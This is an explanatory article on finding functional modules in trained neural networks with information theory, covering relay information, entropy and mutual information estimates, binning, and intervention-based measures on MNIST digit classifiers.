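# Finding functional modules in trained neural networks with information theory

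## What a functional module is, and how information is measured

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, joined by weighted connections. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. Most trained networks perform several functions at once, and no engineer decides which neurons perform each one. A functional module is a set of neurons that together perform one identifiable function, such as recognising one digit. Finding these modules in a trained network is hard.

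Some methods for finding functional modules use information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty in bits. The central study, *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, February 2023), proposes a score for the information that a set of neurons passes from input to output, and a search for the smallest set that passes all of it. Hintze and Adami were motivated partly by the question of trust in systems that nobody can interpret, and partly by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose its ability to do one task when it trains on a second. They suspect that this forgetting is related to a lack of separate modules.

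### A small network that reads digits

The standard test bed is MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The ordinary network in Hintze and Adami's study has 784 inputs, one per pixel, a hidden layer of 20 neurons, and 10 output neurons, one per digit. A hidden neuron multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. The output neurons do the same with the 20 hidden values, and the network's answer is the digit of the most active output neuron.

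The hidden layer has 15,680 weights coming in and 200 going out, and the image can affect the answer only through 20 numbers. Two things make these numbers hard to inspect by eye, even though there are so few.

The neurons of a layer have no fixed order. Swapping the fourth hidden neuron with the seventeenth, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. The 20 neurons have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orderings, all equivalent, so a neuron's position doesn't indicate its function. The amount of computation doesn't either, because every hidden neuron performs 784 multiplications, a sum and a tanh for each image, whether or not the answer depends on the result. Brains are easier to study in both respects. As Hintze and Adami point out, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the extra oxygen that working tissue consumes, and neurons that share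 a task often sit close together, so a scan shows both activity and location.

### Wiring and function

What a network does have is wiring, and wiring gives the older and easier notion of a module. A structural module is a group of neurons with dense connections inside the group and sparse connections to the rest. The usual measure is $Q$, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives as

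$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of all links at neuron $i$, and $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network. If links were placed at random while each neuron kept its total link strength, the expected strength between $i$ and $j$ would be $k_i k_j/2m$. The factor $\delta$ is 1 when both neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so $Q$ measures how much the total link strength within groups exceeds the amount expected by chance.

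Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, calculate $Q$ for the simple case of two equal groups, each fully connected internally, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. They get $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which ranges from 0 when all possible cross-connections exist to 1/2 when none do. If a tenth of them exist, $Q$ is about 0.41.

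In the digit network, connections alone don't separate the neurons into groups, because every pixel connects to every hidden neuron and every hidden neuron to every output. Any grouping has to come from the sizes of the weights, but a weight's size is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. For example, a large weight on a corner pixel that is blank in every image carries no information about the digit.

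A functional module, by contrast, is a group of units that share a job, however they are wired. Much work on biological networks has assumed that structural modules are also functional ones, but *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) notes that this assumption has been challenged. Béna and Goodman, for example, studied networks in which separate wiring did not by itself produce separate jobs.

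### No agreed definition

There is a popular formula for structural modularity but none for functional modularity. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared modularity to beauty in art, which everybody values and nobody can define. Their 2025 paper still finds no consensus on a functional measure. It starts from four properties in the spirit of the philosopher Jerry Fodor: a module carries out part of a larger job, responds only to certain inputs, can fail without harming other modules, and has limited access to information outside itself. They then measure specialisation in three different ways and find it reassuring that the results roughly agree. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks that repeat the same module many times, also finds the notion of a module poorly defined in AI research. Most of the articles it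 covers use the word for a unit that is both specialised and sparsely connected, which combines a functional criterion with a structural one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a module has to be a set of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and one function of the network depends only on the sum $a+b$ while another depends only on the difference $a-b$. Disabling either neuron damages both functions, so no division of the neurons separates them. The functions can still be separated, because erasing the sum while preserving the difference damages only the first.

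Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, extend this point into a hierarchy. At the strictest level, different functions occupy different neurons. At the next, they separate after a rotation of the activation space, as in the example of sum and difference. At the loosest, they separate after a more general linear transformation. Their test is double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience, which requires that damage to one part impair one function and spare the other, and that damage to another part do the reverse.

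They applied it to recurrent networks (which feed their own activity back in at each time step) trained on 11 cognitive tasks, and reported scores on their index of double dissociation for a pair of tasks with no shared requirements. In networks with the softplus activation function, sets of neurons scored 0.59. In networks with tanh, sets of neurons scored 0.00, rotated subspaces 0.37 and general linear subspaces 0.47.

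The digit network also uses tanh, but it is much simpler and has a different task, so those figures don't carry over to it. They do limit what can be concluded from a negative result. Hintze and Adami's method looks for sets of neurons, so it can find modules only at the strictest of the three levels. If it finds none, the functions may still be separate in a form it can't detect. The term "functional module" below has their meaning, a set of neurons.

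### Entropy and mutual information

The method needs a way to state how much a set of neurons has to do with a digit. Information theory starts from uncertainty, whose measure is entropy. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. This counts only uncertainty about the label, and Hintze and Adami leave aside the far larger uncertainty about which image of a given digit appears.

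The same formula applied to pairs of values gives the joint entropy $H(X,Y)$, which is 2 bits for two independent fair coins. Subtracting $H(Y)$ leaves the conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$, the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

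Mutual information is symmetric and never negative. Timme and Lapish give the example of two coins, each fair on its own, that land the same way 80% of the time. Their joint entropy is about 1.7 bits rather than 2, so each coin provides roughly 0.3 bits of information about the other.

For the digit network, $X_{in}$ is the true digit and $X_{out}$ is the network's answer. Before training, the answers have almost nothing to do with the digits, so $I(X_{in};X_{out})$ is close to zero. If every answer were right, it would reach the full 3.32 bits. But a network can score 3.32 bits without being right, because mutual information measures how well one variable determines the other. A network that always answered 8 for a 3 and 3 for an 8, and got every other digit right, would also score 3.32 bits. Mutual information also doesn't explain the mechanism. Timme and Lapish note that if two neurons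 share 0.05 bits, their activities are related to some extent, but this doesn't show whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### Conditional and three-way information

A hidden layer has many neurons, and what one of them adds depends on what the others already provide. Conditional mutual information handles this. It is the information between $X$ and $Z$ that remains when $Y$ is already known:

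$$I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) - H(X|Y,Z)$$

Conditioning on a third variable can raise or lower the mutual information between two others. If three fair coins always land alike, any two of them share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits given the third, because the third already determines both. Mutual information rises instead when two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads if at least one of them does, and tails otherwise. The first two share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits given the third, because if it shows heads and one of the pair shows tails, the other must be heads.

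The last quantity is the information that three variables share. In terms of entropies it is

$$I(X;Y;Z) = H(X)+H(Y)+H(Z)-H(X,Y)-H(X,Z)-H(Y,Z)+H(X,Y,Z)$$

The long formula is easier to grasp after regrouping. The terms $H(X)+H(Z)-H(X,Z)$ are simply $I(X;Z)$. The remaining four, $H(Y)-H(X,Y)-H(Y,Z)+H(X,Y,Z)$, are the conditional information $I(X;Z|Y)$ written out in entropies, with its sign reversed. Hence

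$$I(X;Y;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z|Y)$$

In words, three-way information is the part of the link between $X$ and $Z$ that disappears once $Y$ is known. Since conditioning can also strengthen a link, the result can be negative, which makes "shared information" a slightly misleading name. Four small systems show the range, in bits:

| System | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ | $I(X;Y;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fair coins that always match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
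| $Y$ and $Z$ are independent coins, $X$ is the pair of them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $X$ and $Y$ are independent coins, $Z$ is heads if either is | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| $X$ and $Y$ are independent coins, $Z$ is heads if they differ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The top row shows pure redundancy. $Y$ and $Z$ each carry the same bit about $X$, so either one is enough. The bottom row shows pure synergy, which is information available only from several variables taken together. Neither $Y$ nor $Z$ alone gives any information about $X$, but together they determine it. Banerjee (2025), in *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering*, calls the three-way quantity co-information and shows that it equals redundancy minus synergy. A value of zero can therefore mean that neither is present or that the two cancel. Some authors reverse the sign and call the result interaction information, which can cause confusion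 when comparing papers.

The three-way information can be negative in a digit reader too. Suppose a network that only has to tell 3s from 8s answers correctly when the pen stroke is thin and wrongly when it is thick. If both digits and both stroke thicknesses are equally common, and digit and thickness are independent, then neither the answer nor a neuron that registers thickness carries any information about the digit by itself. Together, they determine it exactly. The three-way information between digit, neuron and answer is therefore −1 bit.

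Let $Y$ now stand for the states of all 20 hidden neurons. These states determine the output, so $I(X_{in};X_{out}|Y)$ is zero and the three-way information equals $I(X_{in};X_{out})$, which is all the information that passes from input to output. The two can differ when $Y$ covers only part of the layer. Hintze and Adami's score, relay information, is the three-way information for one set of neurons given the states of the others.

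All of these numbers come from observing a network as it runs. In a knockout, the researcher instead disables chosen neurons, here by setting their activation to zero, and checks what the network can no longer do. The two kinds of evidence can disagree when neurons are redundant. Disabling a neuron that carries a lot of information about 3s may not affect how well the network recognizes them if another neuron carries the same information.

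### From bits to a module

The method that follows from these definitions has four steps.

1. Score. A formula gives any candidate set of hidden neurons a number of bits, either for all ten digits together or for a single question such as "is it a 3 or not".
2. Estimate. The formula calls for probabilities, and the researcher has only recordings. So the researcher runs the images through the network, sorts each neuron's activation into a small number of bins, and counts how often each combination occurs.
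3. Search. Twenty neurons form more than a million possible sets. Greedy removal avoids scoring them all by dropping the least informative neuron, one at a time, until none is left.
4. Read off the module. The search yields an order of removal and the information remaining at each stage, and the researcher still has to decide where in that order the module begins.

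## Scoring neurons by the information they relay

The simplest information score for a hidden neuron is its mutual information with the true class, $I(X_{in};Y_j)$, where $Y_j$ is the state of neuron $j$. If all ten digits are equally common, a neuron that is active for 0 to 4 and inactive for 5 to 9 carries 1 bit about the digit. A neuron that is active only for 3s carries 0.47 bits, because it leaves the other nine digits indistinguishable.

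Researchers still use this score. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) computes it for every pair of neuron and labelled concept, then calculates the fraction of neurons that score at least as high on the same concept. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) applies it to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and finds that highly connected neurons tend to carry more information about the class, most clearly between the last layers.

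Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested whether the score identifies the neurons that a network needs. They trained networks on MNIST and two other image collections, ranked the neurons by mutual information with the class, and set more and more of them to zero, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing the lowest-scoring ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. This happened because first-layer neurons carry little information individually, so a common ranking removes them first, even though the second layer depends on them. Within a single layer the ranking mostly worked, at least for networks with the ReLU activation function (which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero). The correlation between a neuron's score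 and its importance was weak for networks with the sigmoid function. The digit network's tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so the sigmoid result may be more relevant here.

The same study tried a score based only on the class for which a neuron stands out most. A perfect detector of 3s then gets 3.32 bits and the neuron that splits the digits in half gets 1 bit, which reverses their order. This score can also fail. If 3s are the easiest digit, every neuron's score may come from 3s, and the ranking then ignores how well the layer separates the other nine digits.

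### What the simple score misses

A neuron can score highly without affecting the network's output. For example, it could distinguish 3s from other digits perfectly but have outgoing weights of zero. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) therefore compares two rankings of neurons in language models. The first is based on how much a neuron's activation, sorted into eight bins, reduces uncertainty about the label. The second is based on how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero. The rankings can disagree because the first is calculated without using the model's output.

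Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from brains. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the information that neural activity carries about a stimulus from the part of it that informs the animal's choice. Activity can be related to both the stimulus and the choice even if its information about the stimulus doesn't inform the choice. Suppose a neuron has several activity levels, which carry information about both the digit and the thickness of the pen stroke. The output uses only this neuron's information about thickness and gets the digit from other neurons. The neuron then has information about both the digit and the answer, but its information about the digit goes unused.

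The simple score also ignores the other neurons, as two examples from Amjad and colleagues show. If two neurons always have the same output and carry a lot of information about the class, both score high, although the network would need only one of them if its weights were adjusted. In the second example, the class is the exclusive or (XOR) of two on/off neurons, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Each neuron may then score zero, because the information is purely synergistic, meaning that it is available only from the two neurons together.

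### Relay information

Hintze and Adami wanted to measure only the information that reaches the output, and to measure it for sets of neurons. They treat the network as a communication channel in which the class $X_{in}$ enters, passes through the hidden layer $Y$, and leaves as the answer $X_{out}$. All the information that the answer contains about the class has to pass through $Y$, so a perfect channel needs a hidden layer with at least as much entropy as the input. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the hidden layer needs at least four on/off neurons.

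They then split the layer into a relay set $Y_R$, the candidate module, and a remainder $Y_0$, which contains all the other neurons. Ideally the remainder plays no part in the channel, for example because its neurons have weights of zero to the inputs or to the outputs. Relay information is the three-way information between class, answer and relay set, given the states of the remainder:

$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out};Y_R\mid Y_0)$$

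The formula becomes much simpler after two steps. Three-way information is a two-way term minus the same term with the third variable known, and this remains true when every term is conditional on $Y_0$:

$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_0) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_R,Y_0)$$

In the last term, $Y_R$ and $Y_0$ together are the whole hidden layer, which determines the output, so this term is zero. (Sorting activations into bins can discard detail that the output depends on, so in practice the term may be slightly above zero.) What remains is

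$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_0)$$

The formula no longer contains the relay set, so the set's score depends entirely on the neurons outside it. The score also can't be negative, unlike three-way information in general.

The second step assumes a network that is always right. Then $X_{out}$ equals $X_{in}$, and the information between them is just the uncertainty about the class:

$$I_R = H(X_{in}\mid Y_0) = H(X_{in}) - I(X_{in};Y_0)$$

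A set's score is the uncertainty about the class that is left once the state of the remainder is known. The score is zero if the remainder alone determines the digit, however much information the set's own neurons carry, and the full 3.32 bits if the remainder carries no information about the digit. Hintze and Adami describe relay information as the amount that passes through a set and not through other neurons of the channel. This description fits some of the examples below better than others.

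To find the module for one digit, they replace the ten-way class with a yes/no variable $Z_i$, which states whether the image shows digit $i$, and reduce the answer to a matching yes/no variable $X_{out}^{(i)}$. This gives the particular relay information:

$$I_R(i) = I(Z_i;X_{out}^{(i)};Y_R\mid Y_0)$$

The same steps apply, so for a network that is always right, the score equals $H(Z_i\mid Y_0)$. Its maximum is lower than that of the score for all digits, because the question "is it a 3 or not" has an entropy of only 0.47 bits when one image in ten shows a 3. The ten maxima add up to 4.69 bits, more than the 3.32 bits for the digit as a whole. The ten questions overlap, since an image that shows a 3 can't show an 8, so their scores are not shares of a common total.

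### A network with four classes

For example, suppose there are four equally likely classes, each coded by two bits, $A$ and $B$. The hidden layer has three neurons. Neuron 1 equals $A$, neuron 2 equals $B$, and neuron 3 is constant. The output uses $A$ and $B$ to identify the class and is always correct. The table gives the relay information in bits, for all four classes together and for the single class in which $A$ and $B$ are both 1.

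| Relay set | Remainder | All classes | Class $A=B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 | 0.811 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.811 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for all classes are as one would hope. Neurons 1 and 2 together relay all the information, each alone relays half, and the constant neuron relays none. The individual scores add up to the joint score because $A$ and $B$ are independent and the output requires both in full.

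For the single class, the two neurons' separate scores don't add up to the score of the pair. The question "is it the class $A=B=1$" has an entropy of 0.811 bits, since the answer is yes one time in four. Neuron 1's score is the uncertainty left when only the remainder is known, and the remainder reveals $B$. Half the time $B$ is 0, which rules the class out and leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time $B$ is 1, and the answer depends on $A$, which leaves 1 bit. Neuron 1 therefore scores the average, 0.5 bits. Neuron 2 gets the same score by the same reasoning, so the separate scores total 1 bit, while the pair scores 0.811 bits.

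The surplus arises because relay information scores each neuron as if the others were already known. If $A$ is learned first, it provides 0.311 bits about the class, and $B$ then provides 0.5. In the opposite order, $B$ provides 0.311 bits and $A$ provides 0.5. The total is 0.811 bits in both cases. Relay information gives each neuron 0.5 bits, so adding the two scores counts some information twice. The simple score gives each neuron 0.311 bits, so the sum is less than the total.

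*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) explains why this happens. Conditioning on a variable removes redundant information but adds synergistic information, so it doesn't simply subtract the variable's influence. The paper mainly criticizes transfer entropy, a widely used measure of the information that one time series passes to another. In its example, each new value of a series $Y$ is the XOR of the previous values of $X$ and $Y$. Transfer entropy attributes 1 bit to $X$, but if one takes the variables in the other order, the same bit appears to come from $Y$'s own past. This single bit comes from the two series together. A digit reader can show the same pattern. If the class is the XOR of two independent, evenly balanced hidden neurons and the output is always right, each neuron alone has a relay information of 1 bit, and so does the pair.

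The description "through this set, and not through other neurons" fails here. Both neurons are needed to relay the bit, yet each neuron's score includes the whole bit. That may be right for judging whether a neuron is necessary, because the network would lose the bit if either neuron were removed. But the scores of single neurons can't be added to get the score of a module.

### A copy in the remainder

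Hintze and Adami condition on the remainder because an inert neuron, which neither reads from the input nor writes to the output, might still copy the state of a neuron that relays information. Without the condition, the copy would seem to be a relay because it would share information with class and answer. They consider such copies unlikely in the digit network but more common in recurrent networks, networks with several layers, and brains.

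The smallest test case has two equally likely classes. A relay neuron $R$ has the value 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the output follows $R$. A second neuron, $C$, always has the same value as $R$ but has no effect on the output. If $C$ is the relay set and $R$ is the remainder, $C$ would score 1 bit without the condition. The condition correctly lowers this score to zero, because $R$ already determines the class.

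Now take $R$ as the relay set, so that $C$ is the remainder. $C$ reveals the class just as well, and the relay information of $R$ is

$$I_R = H(X_{in}) - I(X_{in};C) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

$R$ relays all the information but scores zero because $C$ has identical states. $C$ has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the output. But the formula uses only the neurons' states, so it gives $R$ and $C$ the same score. Only the pair $\{R,C\}$ gets the full bit, so here the pair scores more than its neurons do separately, the reverse of the four-class case.

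An inexact copy also lowers the score of $R$. If $C$ matches $R$ 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both classes, it carries 0.53 bits about the class, and the score of $R$ falls to 0.47. Two neurons that carry the same information also cancel each other's scores when both feed the output, and this kind of redundancy is common in larger networks. In one 500-neuron layer of an image classifier, Amjad and colleagues had to disable roughly the 250 most informative neurons before classification failed, although 100 of those were enough for full performance.

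Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, met the same difficulty when defining information flow along a network's connections (edges). They required that information about a message never vanish from every edge and later reappear. Plain mutual information fails this test when a network sends a message $M$ as two pieces, a coin toss $Z$ and the XOR of $M$ and $Z$. Neither piece alone reveals anything about $M$, yet the receiver can recover it from the two together. Conditioning on all the other edges fixes this case but fails when each piece travels along two edges, because the other edges then include a copy of whatever any one edge carries.

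Their remedy is to condition on some of the other edges. An edge carries information about the message if knowing at least one subset of the other edges, possibly empty, makes it informative. This definition passes their test, but it has two drawbacks here. It gives a yes or no instead of an amount, and it requires a search through subsets even for a single edge. It also wouldn't separate $R$ from $C$ if applied to neurons, since each is informative with nothing else known. No score based only on states could separate them.

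### When the network makes errors

The search for modules also relies on a property that Hintze and Adami state: a subset can't have more information than a set that contains it. This would let a search shrink the relay set step by step without missing a better, smaller one. The claim is true for a network that is always right, because the relay information is then $H(X_{in}\mid Y_0)$, and moving a neuron from the relay set to the remainder can't increase the uncertainty that the remainder leaves.

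The claim can fail when the network makes errors. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and neuron 2 copies it. Neuron 1 is an independent fair coin flip, and the output is the XOR of the two neurons. The output is then independent of the label, so the network is right only half the time. With both neurons in the relay set, the remainder is empty and the relay information is $I(X_{in};X_{out})$, which is 0 bits. If neuron 1 is moved to the remainder, its state and the output together determine the label, so neuron 2 alone scores 1 bit. This is the largest amount by which a subset can outscore the full set when there are two classes.

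The effect also occurs in networks that do better than guessing. If neuron 1 is on only 5% of the time, the network is right 95% of the time and $I(X_{in};X_{out})$ is 0.71 bits. Neuron 2 alone still scores 1 bit, because the state of neuron 1 shows exactly when the output is wrong.

Hintze and Adami prove only that removing a neuron from the set never increases the information that the remaining neurons carry about the output. Their proof doesn't cover relay information, which also involves the label and is conditional on the removed neurons.

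How much could this matter for the digit network? The score can be written as

$$I_R = H(X_{in}\mid Y_0) - H(X_{in}\mid X_{out},Y_0)$$

Moving neurons to the remainder can't raise the first term, so the score can increase only if the second term falls. The second term is at most $H(X_{in}\mid X_{out})$, the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the answer is known, so a subset can't outscore a larger set by more than that. For ten equally likely digits and 96% accuracy, about the level at which Hintze and Adami stopped training, this limit is at most 0.37 bits out of 3.32. For the question about a single digit, it is about 0.06 bits out of 0.47 if the errors are spread evenly. Violations in an accurate network are therefore small compared with the full score, but they could change the order of two sets with similar scores.

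### Observing and intervening

Relay information is an observational measure, calculated from the network's activity as it runs on its usual data. Venkatesh and colleagues chose this kind of measure because one based on intervention requires changing the system, which neuroscientists often can't do.

An observational score can understate how strongly a neuron affects the output. For example, two identical neurons that both feed the output may each affect it strongly and still score zero. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes that any sensible measure of causal strength should rate the influence of one variable on another at least as high as their mutual information given all the other direct causes. For a network that is always right, relay information equals this conditional mutual information between the relay set and the output, so on this view it is a lower bound on the set's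 causal strength.

Observational scores can nevertheless predict the effects of interventions quite well. *Shannon observables* (2025) gives each neuron a "vulnerability", a share of the total information in the system, and compares it with the accuracy lost when the neuron is disabled. In MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each, vulnerability was the only one of six measures that correlated significantly with this loss in all three layers. The other five included the size of a neuron's weights and the variability of its activation. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) used observed information flows to decide which connections to cut in networks trained on biased data. Cutting those with a high flow of bias relative to accuracy gave a better tradeoff between bias and accuracy than cutting at random.

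In an artificial network, though, researchers can set any neuron to any value, so they don't have to rely on observation. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, use this freedom to measure effective information. They replace the activations of a layer $L_1$ with independent random values, spread evenly over the range of the activation function, and compute the mutual information between this noise and the resulting states of the next layer $L_2$:

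$$EI = I(L_1;L_2)\mid do(L_1=H^{max})$$

Here $do$ means that the experimenter sets the values instead of observing them, and $H^{max}$ is the distribution with the highest entropy. As in a randomised trial, any relation between the noise and the result has to come from the connections.

This approach separates the relay from its inert copy. The output depends only on $R$, so when $R$ and $C$ take independent random values, the noise in $R$ transmits 1 bit and the noise in $C$ transmits none. Marrow and colleagues also measure single connections, by randomising one neuron and holding the others in its layer at zero. With tanh, a connection transmits the most information at a weight of about 1.31. Larger weights transmit less because they push the receiving neuron to the ends of its range, where it hardly responds to further change. This is another reason not to judge a neuron's importance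 by the size of its weights.

Unlike relay information, effective information doesn't use class labels, so it can't show which neurons recognise 3s. It also gives equal weight to states that no image produces. In the four-class network, neuron 3 is constant and relays no information. If it had a nonzero weight to the output, noise would make it vary, and it would have positive effective information despite being useless for the task. Marrow and colleagues want this independence from the data because they are interested in how networks respond to unseen inputs, but it is a disadvantage when looking for the module that performs a known function.

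Measuring this information also takes a lot of computation. Their MNIST networks read images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, showing only the digits 0 to 4, and had hidden layers of six neurons. Even so, each measurement took 10 million noise samples. With eight bins per neuron, six neurons have 262,144 possible joint states, whereas the 20 hidden neurons of the digit network would have more than $10^{18}$. Adding up the information for each pair of connected neurons takes less computation, but it misses effects that need several neurons at once.

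Others have adapted the idea to smaller units. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) feeds Gaussian noise into the network, measures the information that reaches each connection, and combines the results into a score for each neuron. It uses these scores to choose which neurons to remove, without needing any data. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) splits effective information into the parts that single variables contribute and the parts that arise only jointly. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) treats a system as a hierarchy of scales, identifies the few that are causally relevant, and suggests analysing the structure of deep networks the same way.

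## Estimating the information from recorded activations

To estimate relay information, a researcher counts how often each combination of activations occurs among the 60,000 training images and treats the frequencies as probabilities. This fails if the activations have unlimited precision, because two images almost never give a neuron exactly the same value. A single neuron's activation would then identify the image and therefore its digit label. Even one neuron outside the relay set would determine the label, so every relay set smaller than the whole layer would have zero relay information.

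*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a deterministic network with tanh neurons, the mutual information between the input and a whole layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, whatever the network has learned. Hintze and Adami therefore reduce each activation to 0 or 1 before calculating entropies. Each image then produces a pattern of 20 bits, and many images can share the same pattern.

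### Where to split the activations

In earlier work, Hintze and Adami split each neuron's activations at the median. In 2023 they switched to k-means clustering with two clusters. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns every activation to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The boundary between the clusters is halfway between the final centres.

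For example, suppose a neuron has these activations for ten images, of which only the last two show a 3:

−0.95, −0.93, −0.92, −0.90, −0.90, −0.88, −0.87, −0.85, 0.90, 0.94

| Method | Boundary | Zeros / ones | Entropy (bits) | Information about "is it a 3" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −0.89 | 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Two-cluster k-means | 0.01 | 8 / 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The median puts three other digits in the same bin as the 3s, which removes two thirds of the neuron's information about them. It always puts half the images in each bin, so it gives every neuron the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Hintze and Adami found the assumption of maximum entropy inappropriate for most neurons.

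K-means has a weakness too, because it makes two clusters even when a neuron barely responds. Without the two 3s, it would still divide the other eight activations into groups of three and five, although they differ by at most 0.1. If a neuron has three activation levels, k-means also has to merge two of them.

### What binning loses

The simplified formula for relay information assumed that the hidden layer determines the output. After binning, this may no longer be true. Activations of 0.2 and 0.9 can both become 1, although the output neurons respond to them differently. The formula then keeps its second term:

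$$I_R = I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y_0) - I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the whole binned layer, so the second term lowers every relay set's score by the same amount. The ranking therefore depends only on the first term, which depends on the binned states of the remainder. If all of a neuron's information about the digit lies in the difference between activations of 0.2 and 0.9, binning makes the neuron look uninformative.

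Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, analysed the same networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins per neuron and found that the estimated information rose with the number of bins. With 30 bins, the estimates for a ReLU network violated the data-processing inequality, the rule that a later layer can't contain more information about the label than an earlier one.

They then trained networks whose activations could take only a fixed number of values, so they could calculate the information exactly. Networks with 16 values per neuron fitted the data worse than networks with 256. Hintze and Adami use only two values per neuron, but their network still computes with the full activations, so the lost precision affects only the measurement.

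Finer bins don't solve the problem either. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative results from a network that narrowed to two neurons and was about 90% accurate. Networks without such a narrow layer were over 95% accurate, but the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training, even when each neuron was limited to 256 values. Useful estimates for these networks require coarser bins, and the results then depend on the bins.

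A binned estimate largely reflects how the activations cluster. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a proof of this for the information between the input and a layer. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates that if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most images fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) avoids fixed bins by fitting the boundaries to the distribution of activations, as k-means also does by a different method.

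### Too few images for the possible patterns

Twenty binary neurons have 1,048,576 possible patterns, far more than the 60,000 training images. With so few samples, entropy estimated from observed frequencies tends to be too low. For example, two tosses of a fair coin land the same way half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits. Otherwise the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the average estimate from observed frequencies never exceeds the true entropy, whatever the distribution.

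For $M$ states and $N$ samples, the underestimate in bits is approximately

$$\Delta H = \frac{M-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

With all 1,048,576 patterns in play and 60,000 images, this gives about 12.6 bits. With only ten patterns, it gives about 0.0001 bits.

The formula holds only when samples far outnumber states, so 12.6 bits isn't a realistic estimate of the error. If all patterns were equally likely, the true entropy would be 20 bits and the estimate about 15.8, an error of about 4.2 bits. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that samples must far outnumber states for the error to vanish in the worst case. The Miller–Madow correction, which adds $\Delta H$ back to the estimate, doesn't remove this requirement.

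Too few samples tend to make the mutual information estimate too high, because the formula subtracts the joint entropy, which is usually underestimated the most because the joint distribution has the most states. If every image has its own activation pattern, the patterns appear to determine the digit perfectly, even if the labels are random. For an accurate network, relay information falls as the remainder's information about the digit rises, so too few samples make the relay information estimate too low. The effect is greatest for small relay sets, because their remainders contain the most neurons.

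### Are there really only ten patterns?

Hintze and Adami acknowledge that 60,000 images could not cover a million patterns. They argue that a trained network uses far fewer, because its output has an entropy of only about 3.32 bits and training pushes the hidden layer's entropy towards a similar value. They report a measured hidden-layer entropy of 3.319 bits, which they convert into about ten effective states ($2^{3.319}$).

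They also clustered the original activations with k-means, using different numbers of clusters. The distances within clusters stopped falling sharply at about ten clusters. In a plot of the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations vary most, the images grouped by digit.

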